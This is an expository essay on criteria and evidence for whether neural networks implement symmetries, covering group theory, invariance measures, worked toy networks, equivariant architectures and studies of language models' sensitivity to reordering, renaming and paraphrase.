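# When does a neural network implement a symmetry? Criteria and evidence

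## What could it mean to say that a network has a symmetry?

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some chosen property of an object unchanged. Rotating a square by 90 degrees moves its corners but gives the same square, and swapping two numbers changes their order but not their sum. Many machine-learning tasks have symmetries. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, and a molecule's energy does not depend on its orientation. Researchers therefore often report that a trained network "is invariant to rotation" or "has learned the group structure" of its data.

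Such reports can mean several things, because a symmetry can be looked for in several places in a network. A neural network is a function built out of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights. The numbers computed between input and output are the network's activations, or hidden values, and each comes from one hidden neuron. A symmetry may show up in the outputs but not in the hidden values, or the other way round. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) observe in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* that what people mean when they call a model "invariant" depends strongly on the context.

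### Groups, actions and orbits

A *group* is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo. It contains an identity e, which does nothing, and an inverse for each element, and composition is associative: (gh)k = g(hk). The smallest nontrivial group has two elements, the identity and a mirror flip m, with mm = e. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* notes that the numbers 1 and −1 under multiplication form the same group. The rotations of an image by multiples of 90 degrees form a group of four elements, e, r, r² and r³, called C4. The permutations of n objects form a group with n! elements. For n = 2, the elements are the identity and the swap s, and since ss = e, this is the mirror group again.

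A group specifies only how its elements compose. An *action* is a rule for how each element moves the points of some space, such that applying h and then g has the same effect as applying gh. One group can act on many spaces. For example, a quarter turn sends the point (x, y) of the plane to (−y, x), moves each pixel of a square image to another position, and leaves the label "cat" unchanged. The *orbit* of an input is the set of all its transformed versions. Under the swap, the orbit of (5, 2) contains (5, 2) and (2, 5), while the orbit of (4, 4) contains only (4, 4). Under C4, the orbit of an ordinary photograph contains four images, while the orbit of a picture of a centred disc contains only one because every rotation leaves the picture unchanged.

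When the group acts by invertible matrices, the action is a *group representation*. The full term distinguishes it from a network's internal representation, which means its hidden values. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) represents the swap of two coordinates, and the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) represents a quarter turn of the plane.

Some group representations split into smaller ones. For example, a pair of numbers can be described by its sum x1+x2 and its difference x1−x2 instead of by x1 and x2. The swap s leaves the sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the difference, so the two-dimensional group representation splits into two one-dimensional pieces. The sum gives the *trivial* representation, in which every element acts as multiplication by 1, and the difference gives the *sign* representation, in which s acts as multiplication by −1. A group representation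 that does not split further is an *irreducible representation*, or *irrep*. The quarter turn of the plane is an irrep over the real numbers, because a 90-degree rotation maps no line through the origin to itself. It does split over the complex numbers, as happens for every commutative group. The complex irreps for cyclic shifts of n positions are the functions e^(2πikt/n), the waves of ordinary Fourier analysis.

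### Invariance and equivariance

A function f is *invariant* if f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group and every input x considered, so f takes a single value on each orbit. It is *equivariant* if f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), where ρ is a fixed action on the outputs. Invariance is the case where ρ(g) does nothing.

Image segmentation, which labels every pixel, calls for equivariance, since the mask should shift when the image does. Image classification calls for invariance. Standard convolutional networks combine the two. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains that their convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts, and that a final pooling step, which averages over positions, makes the result invariant. In practice, both properties are only approximate because of image borders and coarse sampling. Group convolutions extend the same design to rotations and flips.

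The definition requires invariance only on "every input considered", so a function can be invariant on all the images in a data set but not on an image outside it.

### The task, the function, the computation and the weights

Whether a task has a symmetry depends on the correct answers, not on the network. Pathologists can lay a tissue sample on the microscope either way up, so *Geometric Deep Learning* counts flips as symmetries of the task of segmenting tissue images. Flipping a road sign, however, may change its meaning. Rotation preserves the correct label in most object recognition, but a half turn makes a 6 into a 9. The companion chapter *Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* concludes from this case that symmetries are "inherently a user-specified notion". The user also has to specify the group, because correct answers have far more symmetries than anyone cares about. For example,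 exchanging any two images with the same label, while leaving every other image in place, is also a label-preserving, invertible transformation.

The data can have or lack a symmetry regardless of whether the labels have it. A data distribution is invariant if transformed inputs occur exactly as often as the originals. Rotating photographs of cats preserves their correct labels but changes the distribution, because cats in photographs are mostly upright.

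The function a network computes may not have the same symmetries as its task. Before training, a randomly initialised network will usually lack the task's symmetries, and a network can also have a symmetry that its task lacks. For example, a digit classifier with perfect rotation invariance would assign the same label to a 6 and an upside-down 6, so it could not distinguish 6 from 9.

Most disagreements about learned symmetry concern the internal computation behind the network's function, specifically what happens to the hidden values when someone transforms the input.

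The weights also have symmetries, which are easy to confuse with the other kinds. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a symmetry of this kind as a group acting on the weights θ such that f(gθ, x) = f(θ, x) for all g, θ and x. The standard example is reordering hidden neurons. If a network's output is a sum with one term for each hidden neuron, then reordering the neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes only the order of the terms and leaves the sum the same. By the count in *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a plain layered network with hidden layers of n1, …, nL neurons has at least n1!·n2!⋯nL! such reorderings, which is more than 13 trillion for two hidden layers of ten neurons each.

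Reordering a network's hidden neurons leaves its function unchanged, but this does not imply that the function is symmetric in its inputs. For example, the network ReLU(x1−x2) + 2·ReLU(x2−x1) has two hidden neurons, which can be listed in either order. It outputs 3 for the input (5, 2) and 6 for (2, 5), so its function is not invariant to swapping the inputs.

### Three networks for one function

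Suppose three networks each take two numbers and output the distance between them, |x1−x2|, but differ in other ways. All three are invariant to swapping the inputs.

Network A has two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1−x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2−x1), and outputs h1 + h2. At most one neuron is above zero, so the output is the distance between x1 and x2. Swapping the inputs swaps the hidden values and leaves the output unchanged. For example, the hidden values are (3, 0) for input (5, 2) and (0, 3) for input (2, 5), and the output is 3 both times.

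Network B computes r = ReLU(x1−x2) and also carries the plain difference u = x1−x2 to the output through a skip connection, a path that bypasses the ReLU. Its output is 2r−u. For (5, 2), r = 3 and u = 3, so the output is 6−3 = 3. For (2, 5), r = 0 and u = −3, so the output is 0+3 = 3. The swap replaces u by −u and r by ReLU(−u). Since ReLU(−u) = ReLU(u)−u for every number u, the new r equals r−u. The swap therefore sends (r, u) to (r−u, −u), a linear mixture of the old values. Doing it twice gives (r−u+u, u) = (r, u), as the rule ss = e requires.

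Network C finds the larger and smaller of its two inputs, then subtracts. Swapping the inputs 5 and 2 leaves its hidden values at (5, 2).

| Network | Hidden values for (5, 2) | Hidden values for (2, 5) | Effect of the swap on them | Output for either input | Outputs for (5, 2) and (2, 5) with the second hidden value set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | permutes them | 3 | 3 and 0 |
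| B | (3, 3) | (0, −3) | (r, u) → (r−u, −u) | 3 | 6 and 0 |
| C | (5, 2) | (5, 2) | none | 3 | 5 and 5 |

A and B are closely related, because the invertible linear map r = h1, u = h1−h2 turns A's hidden values into B's. Both group representations split into one trivial and one sign irrep. The invariant piece is h1+h2 in A and 2r−u in B, and the piece that changes sign is x1−x2 in both.

The skip connection makes B's mixture possible. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, show that if every layer is equivariant and all hidden values pass through a ReLU, the group can only permute the hidden values and rescale them by positive factors. B's rule can include minus signs because u bypasses the ReLU. The skip connection also stops B's neurons from being interchangeable. Exchanging the weights of r and u changes the output to 2u−r, which is −6 for the input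 (2, 5). *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) lists linear residual connections, which are skip connections of this general kind, among the known ways to break the interchangeability of hidden neurons.

### Four criteria

A, B and C give identical outputs for every pair of numbers. Someone who says that one of them "has the swap symmetry" may be using any of four criteria.

- A network meets the *behavioural criterion* if its outputs respect the symmetry: f(gx) = f(x), or f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x) in the equivariant case.
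- It meets the *presence criterion* if one can find information about the symmetry in its activations or weights.
- It meets the *activation criterion* if a layer's activations transform by a *hidden action*, a fixed action of the group on the hidden values, whenever the input is transformed.
- It meets the *causal criterion* if its symmetric behaviour depends on the internal structure in question, as interventions on that structure show.

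All three networks behave symmetrically, but whether the symmetry is present inside them depends on what one looks for. The hidden values of A and B contain only the difference between the two inputs, including which was larger. Both numbers can be recovered from C's hidden values, but not which input was larger. A also has a mirrored pair of neurons, with incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which B lacks.

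A finer way to look for evidence of a symmetry is to split each hidden value into parts, one for each irrep. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) does this with characters, the traces of the irreps' matrices. For the swap, this only requires averaging. If h is a hidden value, its invariant part is (h(x) + h(sx))/2, and the part that changes sign is (h(x) − h(sx))/2. For h1 in network A at the input (5, 2), both parts are 1.5. For the larger number in network C, they are 5 and 0. Every function of the input can be split this way, so only the sizes of the parts are informative.

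A, B and C all meet the activation criterion too, each with a different hidden action. A test for permutations alone would accept A but reject B, and a test for unchanged hidden values would accept only C. Researchers can also test for equivariance without guessing the action. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) uses mutual information, which measures how far one set of values determines another, and shows that exact equivariance requires maximal mutual information between the activations for original and transformed inputs.

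The criterion excludes some networks. Bökman and Kahl give the example of a network with a single hidden neuron, ReLU(x1), whose output weight is zero. Its output is always 0, so it is invariant. But the inputs (5, 2) and (5, 7) both produce the hidden value 5, and after the swap they produce 2 and 7, so no rule can take the old hidden value to the new one. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove that this cannot happen in networks without such idle parts, provided that the network's function determines its weights up to transformations like relabelling.

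Idle parts are also why we need a separate causal criterion. Suppose we add A's two neurons to network C and give them output weights of zero. Swapping the inputs permutes the pair exactly as it does in A, so a search for a hidden action would find one. But setting both neurons to any value leaves the output unchanged. The enlarged network's invariance depends on the sorting step. If x1 and x2 go straight into the subtraction, the outputs for (5, 2) and (2, 5) become 3 and −3.

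Interventions can distinguish networks that agree on every input. If we run each network on (2, 5) and swap its two hidden values before the last step, A still outputs 3, but B outputs −6 and C outputs −3. If we instead apply B's own rule to B's hidden values, B outputs 3 again.

Even so, interventions may not rule out all but one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports tests on networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network. The verdict can also depend on the level of description. C computes the larger number as x2 + ReLU(x1−x2). The larger number stays the same under the swap, but the ReLU term changes if we count it as a separate hidden value.

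### Predictions about new inputs and altered networks

The choice of criterion matters because each criterion supports different predictions. Suppose we test a network on all 100 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 9 and find it invariant to the swap. A stored table of 100 answers would pass the same test, so the result doesn't show whether the network is invariant on (12, 3). If we inspect the weights and find A's structure, two mirrored neurons with equal output weights, then we know the network is invariant on every pair of numbers, because the swap only reorders a sum. Measuring a hidden action on the same 100 pairs, without inspecting the weights, would establish it only for those pairs.

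Bökman and Kahl describe how the gap could arise in image classification. If an important feature occurs in several orientations in every training image, a network can do well by detecting it in only one. The network is then invariant on the given data, but not on an image that shows the feature only in an orientation it doesn't detect. Kvinge and colleagues found that the invariance networks learned from training on transformed images carried over only mildly to corrupted images. On images from an entirely different domain, the networks sometimes looked invariant, but Kvinge and colleagues warn that the networks may simply have been insensitive to such inputs.

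The three distance networks differ most when altered. With arbitrary output weights a and b on the two hidden values, network A stays invariant to the swap only if a = b, and network B only if b = −a/2. Network C stays invariant for every choice of weights, because its hidden values are the same for both orders. For the same reason, C's hidden values are useless for a new task that depends on order, such as reporting which input is larger, whereas the last step of A or B could be retrained to do this. C's last step can learn the sum of the inputs, which the hidden values of A and B do not contain.

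Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a similar contrast between two networks that draw a picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The first draws a skull that is almost symmetric between left and right. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the parents of each generation. To make the second, the researchers rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers and replaced its weights with random ones. They then trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

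The two networks differ internally. Their input is a position in the picture, so one can plot each hidden neuron's output as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists from layer to layer, much as C's invariance persists whatever follows the sorting step. In the trained network, the two halves do not match until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. Most changes to the evolved network produced other orderly skulls, for instance with a taller mouth, although one change closed only one eye. Changes to the trained network almost always broke the symmetry.

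Kumar and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the analysis in other coordinates and along random directions in weight space. They did this because the trained network could hold the same symmetry in a form that single neurons do not show, just as B's hidden values are a linear recoding of A's. The sweeps in their figures were selected to show both networks at their best, and the complete set is public. The evidence comes from three evolved pictures, so it establishes that networks with matching outputs can respond to changes in opposite ways, but not how often ordinary training produces the fragile kind.

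## What does it show when a network's outputs respect the symmetry?

The behavioural criterion concerns only a network's inputs and outputs, so anyone who can run the network can test it without seeing the weights. The tester runs the network on an input and on a transformed copy, then compares the two outputs. Invariance is usually only approximate in practice, so researchers measure how far the outputs differ.

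### Comparing outputs across an orbit

A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's final scores (its logits) into class probabilities that sum to 1. A crude test checks whether the most probable class stays the same. A finer one compares the full set of probabilities, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over classes c, it is

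KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) ln(p(c)/q(c)).

It is zero when p and q agree on every class and positive otherwise. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, average it over N inputs and K randomly chosen transformations:

error = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(f(xᵢ)‖f(gⱼxᵢ)).

They prefer it to the distance between logits because adding the same number to every logit changes the logits but not the prediction.

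Suppose a classifier sees a photograph in the four orientations of C4. It gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 in three of them and 0.6 in the fourth, with the remaining probability on "dog". The label is "cat" every time, so a test that compares only labels finds no error. If the original photograph is one of the three, its divergence to the fourth is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226, and the average over all four rotations is 0.057. If the original is the fourth, its divergence to each of the others is 0.311 and the average is 0.233. The error is about four times as large for the same four outputs, because the reference now differs from three of them instead of one. Kvinge and colleagues remove this dependence by comparing each output with the average over the orbit, (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), where |G| is the number of group elements. Here the average probability of "cat" is 0.825, and the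 error is 0.052 whichever orientation counts as the original.

For outputs that are not probabilities, such as an energy, a common measure is the relative error ‖f(gx) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖. In the equivariant case, ρ(g)f(x) replaces f(x) in the difference.

### Average, worst case and sampling

An average error can hide a rare failure. In the example, the average error is 0.057, but the worst rotation gives 0.226. The worst-case error matches the definition of invariance more closely, because the definition covers every g in the group.

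A test can cover all four rotations of an image, but a multiple-choice question with ten options has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) defines worst-case accuracy as the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every order, and estimates it from K orders instead of K!. The K orders come from a random Latin square, a grid in which every option appears exactly once in every position. This estimate can be too high but not too low, because the model may fail in an order that wasn't tried.

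A continuous group has infinitely many elements, so a test has to sample them. Rotations can be sampled uniformly using the Haar measure, which in the plane means picking an angle uniformly at random. Shifts and rescalings have no uniform distribution because their size has no upper limit, so the tester must choose a range, and the result holds for that range.

The sampling method can also leave out part of the group. Santos-Escriche and colleagues build each transformation from infinitesimal ones, which reaches only transformations connected to the identity by a continuous path. No sequence of small rotations produces a mirror image, so they add reflections separately. Shifting an image only by whole pixels misses errors that appear when it moves by a fraction of a pixel. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) point this out in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* and instead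 measure the response to infinitesimal transformations.

### Networks that ignore their input

A network that gives the same output for every image is perfectly invariant to rotation and to every other transformation of the image. Kvinge and colleagues found a similar case when they measured the KL error of image classifiers under rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. Networks with random weights had a far lower error than networks trained on rotated digits, and a lower error even than networks whose architecture builds in the symmetry. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network barely responds to its input.

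The remedy is to ask how much the output varies otherwise. Kvinge and colleagues do this for the features just before the final classification step, dividing the error by the typical distance between the features of different images. By that measure the random networks were clearly the least invariant. The same division works for outputs:

normalised error = average of ‖f(gx) − f(x)‖ / average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖,

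where x and x′ are different inputs. For a constant network this is 0/0, so it gives no verdict, as it should. Dividing by the size of the output is not enough. If a network's outputs all lie between 99 and 101 and a rotation changes the output by 1, the relative error is about 1%, but the rotation has moved the output across half its range.

Language models raise the same problem. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) ask models whether a mathematical statement is true, using several wordings. Their "invariance gap" for one theorem is √(p(1−p)), where p is the share of wordings the model answers with "true". The gap is zero whenever the model gives the same answer to every wording, right or wrong, so they rely mainly on the share of theorems that a model gets right in every wording. But all of their theorems are true, so a model that always answered "true" would score perfectly on that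 measure too. Detecting such a model would require including false statements.

### Small errors add up

Suppose that turning any image by 1 degree changes a network's output by at most 0.01. A half turn consists of 180 such steps, so by the triangle inequality it changes the output by at most 180 × 0.01 = 1.8. If the output is a probability, this bound rules nothing out, because a probability can't change by more than 1.

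The errors from small steps might cancel, but they can also add up. Suppose a network assigns an image at angle θ a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 sin θ of being a cat. Each 1-degree rotation changes this probability by less than 0.009, so the network passes the 1-degree test at every angle, yet the probability rises from 0 to 1 between −90 and 90 degrees. A local test guarantees symmetry under large transformations only if the local error is exactly zero everywhere, and even then only for transformations that a series of small steps can reach.

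Errors also accumulate when different transformations combine. If f is exactly invariant to rotations R and to shifts t, then f(tRx) = f(Rx) = f(x), so it is invariant to every combination of the two. But if a rotation and a shift can each change the output by up to 0.05, the combination can change it by up to 0.1. Santos-Escriche and colleagues found that transformers learned combined groups less well than single ones, and they name this as one possible reason. Another possible reason is that shifts and rotations together have six degrees of freedom, against three for either alone, so a fixed number of training examples covers them more thinly.

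### Which group does the network respect?

A network that passes a test on four rotations may also be invariant to other transformations. For example, the average brightness of a square image stays the same under the four rotations, but also under every other rearrangement of the pixels. Similarly, the functions |x1−x2|, x1+x2 and x1·x2 are all invariant to swapping the two numbers, but each has other symmetries. The first also stays the same if we add 1 to both numbers, the second if we add 1 to one number and subtract 1 from the other, and the third if we double one and halve the other. To tell which symmetry a function has, we need to try transformations outside the claimed group and check that they change the output.

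Such a test has *specificity*, meaning that it could reveal that a network is invariant to too much. Santos-Escriche and colleagues cite one such result from particle physics, where a transformer became invariant to the rotations SO(2), as the task required, but not to SL(4), a much larger group of linear maps. In one of their own tests, where the wrong group does harm, the data consist of eight Tetris-like shapes made of four blocks each, and two of the shapes are mirror images of each other. A network that is invariant to reflections cannot tell those two apart. If all eight shapes are equally common, it can classify at most 7/8 of them correctly, or 87.5%. Low accuracy reveals the excess invariance here only because the labels distinguish the mirror images. When no label depends on a distinction, accuracy doesn't show whether the network has kept it.

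### Larger transformations than in training

Many networks become invariant through data augmentation, or training on randomly transformed copies of the data. Good results on a test that uses the same range of transformations as the training may not carry over to a wider range. For example, a network trained on turns below 90 degrees may not be invariant to a 150-degree turn, even though that is the same as two 75-degree turns. Invariance to small turns would imply invariance to large ones if it held at every input, including objects already turned, but the training includes no examples of the second turn, from 75 to 150 degrees.

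Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested this with point clouds, sets of points in space that trace the surface of an object such as a chair. They trained the networks on rotations of up to 90 degrees, shifts of up to 1.5 units and enlargements of up to 1.5 times. The harder test used rotations of 90 to 180 degrees, shifts of 1.5 to 3 units and enlargements of 1.5 to 2 times. They compared three architectures with about 51,000 weights each. DeepSets processes every point separately and adds up the results. PointNet has extra modules that can learn to realign the object. The transformer relates every point to every other through attention, which computes weighted averages over the points.

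Larger scales had little effect on any of the three models. Under larger shifts, DeepSets did little better than random guessing, while the transformer was slightly more accurate than PointNet and had much smaller invariance errors. The transformer nearly matched PointNet on rotations and reflections, even though the transformer has no realignment module. In a separate test on molecules, the transformer again kept most of its performance under larger transformations, but did worst on shifts.

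This is good evidence that a learned invariance can extend beyond its training range, and that architectures with similar results inside that range can differ sharply outside it. But the harder test also covers a limited range. The objects span about two units, so a shift of 3 moves an object by about one and a half times its width, and a much larger shift, such as 30, remains untested.

### Language models: order, names and wording

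Some changes to a prompt should not change a language model's answer. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question is a group action in the strict sense, by the permutations of the options. The letter of the answer should move with its option (equivariance), and the result should be invariant once the tester translates the letter back into the option. Consistent renaming is similar. *LGMT* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, defines it as replacing every occurrence of a symbol with a fresh one, which leaves the logical form intact. Paraphrase is looser because nobody has a list of rewordings that compose and can be undone, so testers use sets of sentences they judge to mean the same.

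In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested whether reordering the input changed the answers of 18 models that accept text and images, all available in May 2026. They tried six orders for each question and counted a flip if the six answers were not all the same. Reordering the answer options produced flips on 9% of questions for ChatGPT 5.5, 11% for Gemini-Pro 3.1 and 13% for Claude Opus 4.7. The average over all 18 models was 36%. They also reordered documents, images and other evidence. Across all five kinds of reordering, the best model, Gemini-Pro 3.1, still flipped on 13.4% of trials.

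A language model may also change its answer when the prompt is identical. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore ran some questions six times in one fixed order and subtracted that flip rate. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, about half to three quarters of the flips remained for the two Gemini models they checked. Without this control, a tester would also attribute the rest to order. Testing only six orders can miss flips, however, so the flip rates are lower bounds for questions with more than six possible orders.

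The result also depends on which orders are tested. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) moves the options round in a cycle, which for four options covers only 4 of the 24 orders. A model could choose the same option in all four and still choose a different one when two neighbouring options are swapped.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network's outputs respect a symmetry, because gains on some inputs cancel losses on others. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports that shuffling the candidate labels changed the accuracy of open-weight models by about 1 percentage point at most. Yet general-purpose language models gave the same prediction in all three random orders on only 55–57% of samples, and models fine-tuned for such decisions did so on 66–80%. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), renaming the identifiers in hardware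 code raised one model's accuracy by 9.8 points, even though the model then failed on 19.5% of the cases it had previously got right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested paraphrases on 13 models and four benchmarks, and found only modest changes in overall accuracy but mismatches on up to 23% of questions or slightly more. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly reports accuracy in the original order, average accuracy over orders, the share of questions right in every order, and the share answered the same way in every order, right or wrong.

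Easy questions can hide a bias as well. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites experiments by Tamba in which four models showed a statistically detectable preference for certain answer positions only when their accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95%. Above that range, the models were right so often that position could change few of their answers.

Renaming gives the clearest example of two models that score the same on one test but differently on another. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked models to predict the output of short Python programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.24%. When the researchers replaced all names in the programs with names drawn at random from popular Python projects, Gemini 3 Pro still scored 98.37%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 75.75%.

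It is less clear that renaming itself lowered GPT-5.2's score. Other rewrites that preserve a program's behaviour also lowered it, to 76.40%. When Spiess and colleagues kept the original programs and only lengthened the instructions, the model again scored about 76%. One explanation is that GPT-5.2 had been exposed to the benchmark in its published form, which raised its score to 99%, and that 76% is closer to its normal level. Either way, the model is not invariant to renaming, but the cause may have little to do with renaming in particular.

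### Accuracy on every version

Thomas and Thomas separate inconsistency under paraphrase from ignorance by looking only at theorems that a model gets right in the standard wording. All nine of their models got 43 theorems right in that wording. When these theorems were reworded, the share that a model got wrong ranged from 4.7% (DeepSeek V3) to 41.9% (Claude Haiku 4.5).

They also found that many paraphrases were faulty. In one category, 7 of the 15 paraphrases they audited did not mean the same as the original, so changing the answer was correct. Their audit flags a paraphrase when at least six of the nine models fail it after passing the standard wording. This method takes little work, but it is reliable only if models rarely share a real weakness.

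That assumption can fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four easy questions, an original and three variants. In one spatial reasoning family that had passed a manual check, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant. A rule based on agreement between models would have discarded that variant.

Kelly and colleagues' main score is the probability that a model gets all of 16 tries right, four for each of the four questions in a family. The questions are variants of one another that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of an image. The score is not a pure measure of invariance, because it also depends on repeated tries at the same question and because some variants change the correct answer. They estimate it from six tries per question. If c of the six are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4),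 where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They multiply this chance over the four questions. If one of the 24 answers is wrong, its question gets C(5,4)/C(6,4) = 5/15, and the family's score drops from 1 to 1/3.

The five best models were right on 96–98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on the pooled score. Across models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during construction, the figures do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

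The table compares these results with what we would expect if failing one version were independent of failing another. For Kelly and colleagues, passing one version means four correct tries at one question, and the expected value is the share of questions passed this way, raised to the fourth power. For Thomas and Thomas, the expected value is plain accuracy raised to the sixth power, because each theorem has about six rewordings.

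| Model | Source | Right on one version | Right on all versions | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Kelly and colleagues | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Kelly and colleagues | 87.8% | 63.0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Thomas and Thomas | 96.4% | 82% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Thomas and Thomas | 86% | 50% | 40% |

The last two columns are close, so any model with that accuracy would show most of the apparent inconsistency. This is why Thomas and Thomas compare models only on theorems that every model can answer. The closeness also means that success on some versions is weak evidence about the others. Among Kelly and colleagues' twelve best models, 61–85% of the families with any failures had them on only one of the four questions.

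Testers can also search for paraphrases that cause errors. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to produce them, and counts a failure if any of five leads to a wrong answer. Stronger models made fewer errors on a single paraphrase, but on some questions at least one of the five still led to a wrong answer. Passing an ordinary paraphrase test is therefore weaker evidence than passing such a search. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which asks what models would protect first, for example a watercolour or a dog left out in the rain, found no statistically reliable change in four models on 262 reworded prompts, but notes that this does not rule out an effect of arbitrary rewording.

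### Is behaviour enough?

Arguably, behaviour is enough to establish a symmetry claim, because invariance is by definition a property of a function, and users depend on the function. Two networks that give the same output for every input are equally invariant, whatever their internals. Kvinge and colleagues note that users may care only about the data their model will be used on. For that purpose, a large random sample of the data is direct evidence. If 3,000 random tests find no violation, we can be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than about 0.1% of cases drawn from the same source.

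The weak point is the assumption that the untested inputs are drawn from the same source as the tested ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored the same on the published programs, and that score did not indicate which of them would handle new names. DeepSets and the transformer both handled larger scales, but only one handled larger shifts. To predict what a network will do on untested inputs, we need a reason to think that those inputs resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect its outputs, and the test results do not provide that reason.

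More testing, with larger shifts, new names and adversarial paraphrases, gives better evidence that a network respects a symmetry, and it can settle the question for a small finite set of inputs. For larger sets, tests always leave some inputs uncovered, so a claim about all inputs needs a proof from the architecture or the weights, like the one that network A's mirrored neurons allow. Testing can still refute exact invariance, because a single input whose output changes under the transformation is enough, however symmetric the network looks inside.

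## Is it enough that the architecture was designed for the symmetry?

If every layer of an architecture respects a symmetry for all possible weights, we can prove that the trained network respects it on every input, which testing cannot do. But the proof relies on assumptions that networks used in practice often violate.

### Sharing weights

Take a row of numbers x, such as one line of an image. A fully connected layer from n numbers to n numbers has n² separate weights. A convolutional layer instead applies one small filter at every position. With a filter of width three, the output at position i is

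y(i) = w(−1)·x(i−1) + w(0)·x(i) + w(1)·x(i+1).

The layer applies the same three weights at every position, so shifting the input by one step shifts the output by one step. This makes the layer equivariant to shifts, but not to mirror flips. Applying a filter to a flipped row gives the same result as applying the flipped filter to the original row and then flipping the output. A layer is therefore equivariant to flips if it contains the mirror image of each of its filters.

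For example, suppose a layer has the filters (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 1) and treats missing neighbours at the ends as zeros. For the row (0, 0, 1, 3, 0), the first filter gives (0, 0, 2, 7, 3) and the second gives (0, 1, 5, 6, 0). For the flipped row (0, 3, 1, 0, 0), they give (0, 6, 5, 1, 0) and (3, 7, 2, 0, 0). Flipping the input therefore swaps the two output rows, or *channels*, and reverses each one. The mirrored neurons of network A work the same way.

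The next layer receives several channels, and a flip of the image exchanges some of them. Let w_ab be the filter from input channel b to output channel a, and let σ and π be the permutations that a flip causes among the input and output channels. The layer is equivariant if

w_ab(−k) = w_π(a)σ(b)(k)

for all channels a and b and all offsets k. In words, flipping every filter must have the same effect as permuting the channels. Two input and two output channels need four filters with twelve weights in all. If the flip exchanges the channels in each pair, the constraint leaves six of the weights free.

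Layers of this kind are called *group convolutions*. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) studies the version for shifts and quarter turns, which uses each filter in four orientations. An ordinary convolutional network would have to learn separate filters for horizontal and vertical lines. In the group convolution, a quarter turn of the image turns every channel and cycles the four orientations.

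### Stacking the layers

Suppose the first layer satisfies f₁(gx) = ρ₁(g)f₁(x), and the second is equivariant to the action ρ₁ that the first one produces. Then

f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(ρ₁(g)f₁(x)) = ρ₂(g)f₂(f₁(x)).

The same step can be repeated for any number of layers. ReLU acts on each value separately, so permuting the values before or after it gives the same result. Averaging over positions and channels at the end makes the output invariant. The argument does not depend on the free weights, so it holds before, during and after training. Such a network meets both the behavioural criterion and the activation criterion, and its hidden actions are known in advance. Training can also produce equivariant layers in an unconstrained network, but the architecture does not guarantee them.

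The guarantee covers only the symmetry group that the designers chose. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) tested 64 pretrained models that predict the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. They scored each model on each symmetry from 0 to 1, where 1 means exact. Several architectures build in rotations but not reflections. One eSEN model scored 0.977 for rotations and 0.035 for reflections.

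### Borders and subsampling

The argument for shifts assumes a row without ends. In a real image, a shift pushes some pixels out on one side and brings in new ones on the other. Many networks also pad the edges with zeros, which makes the outputs near an edge depend on where the edge is. Quarter turns and flips of a square image avoid this problem because they map the border to itself.

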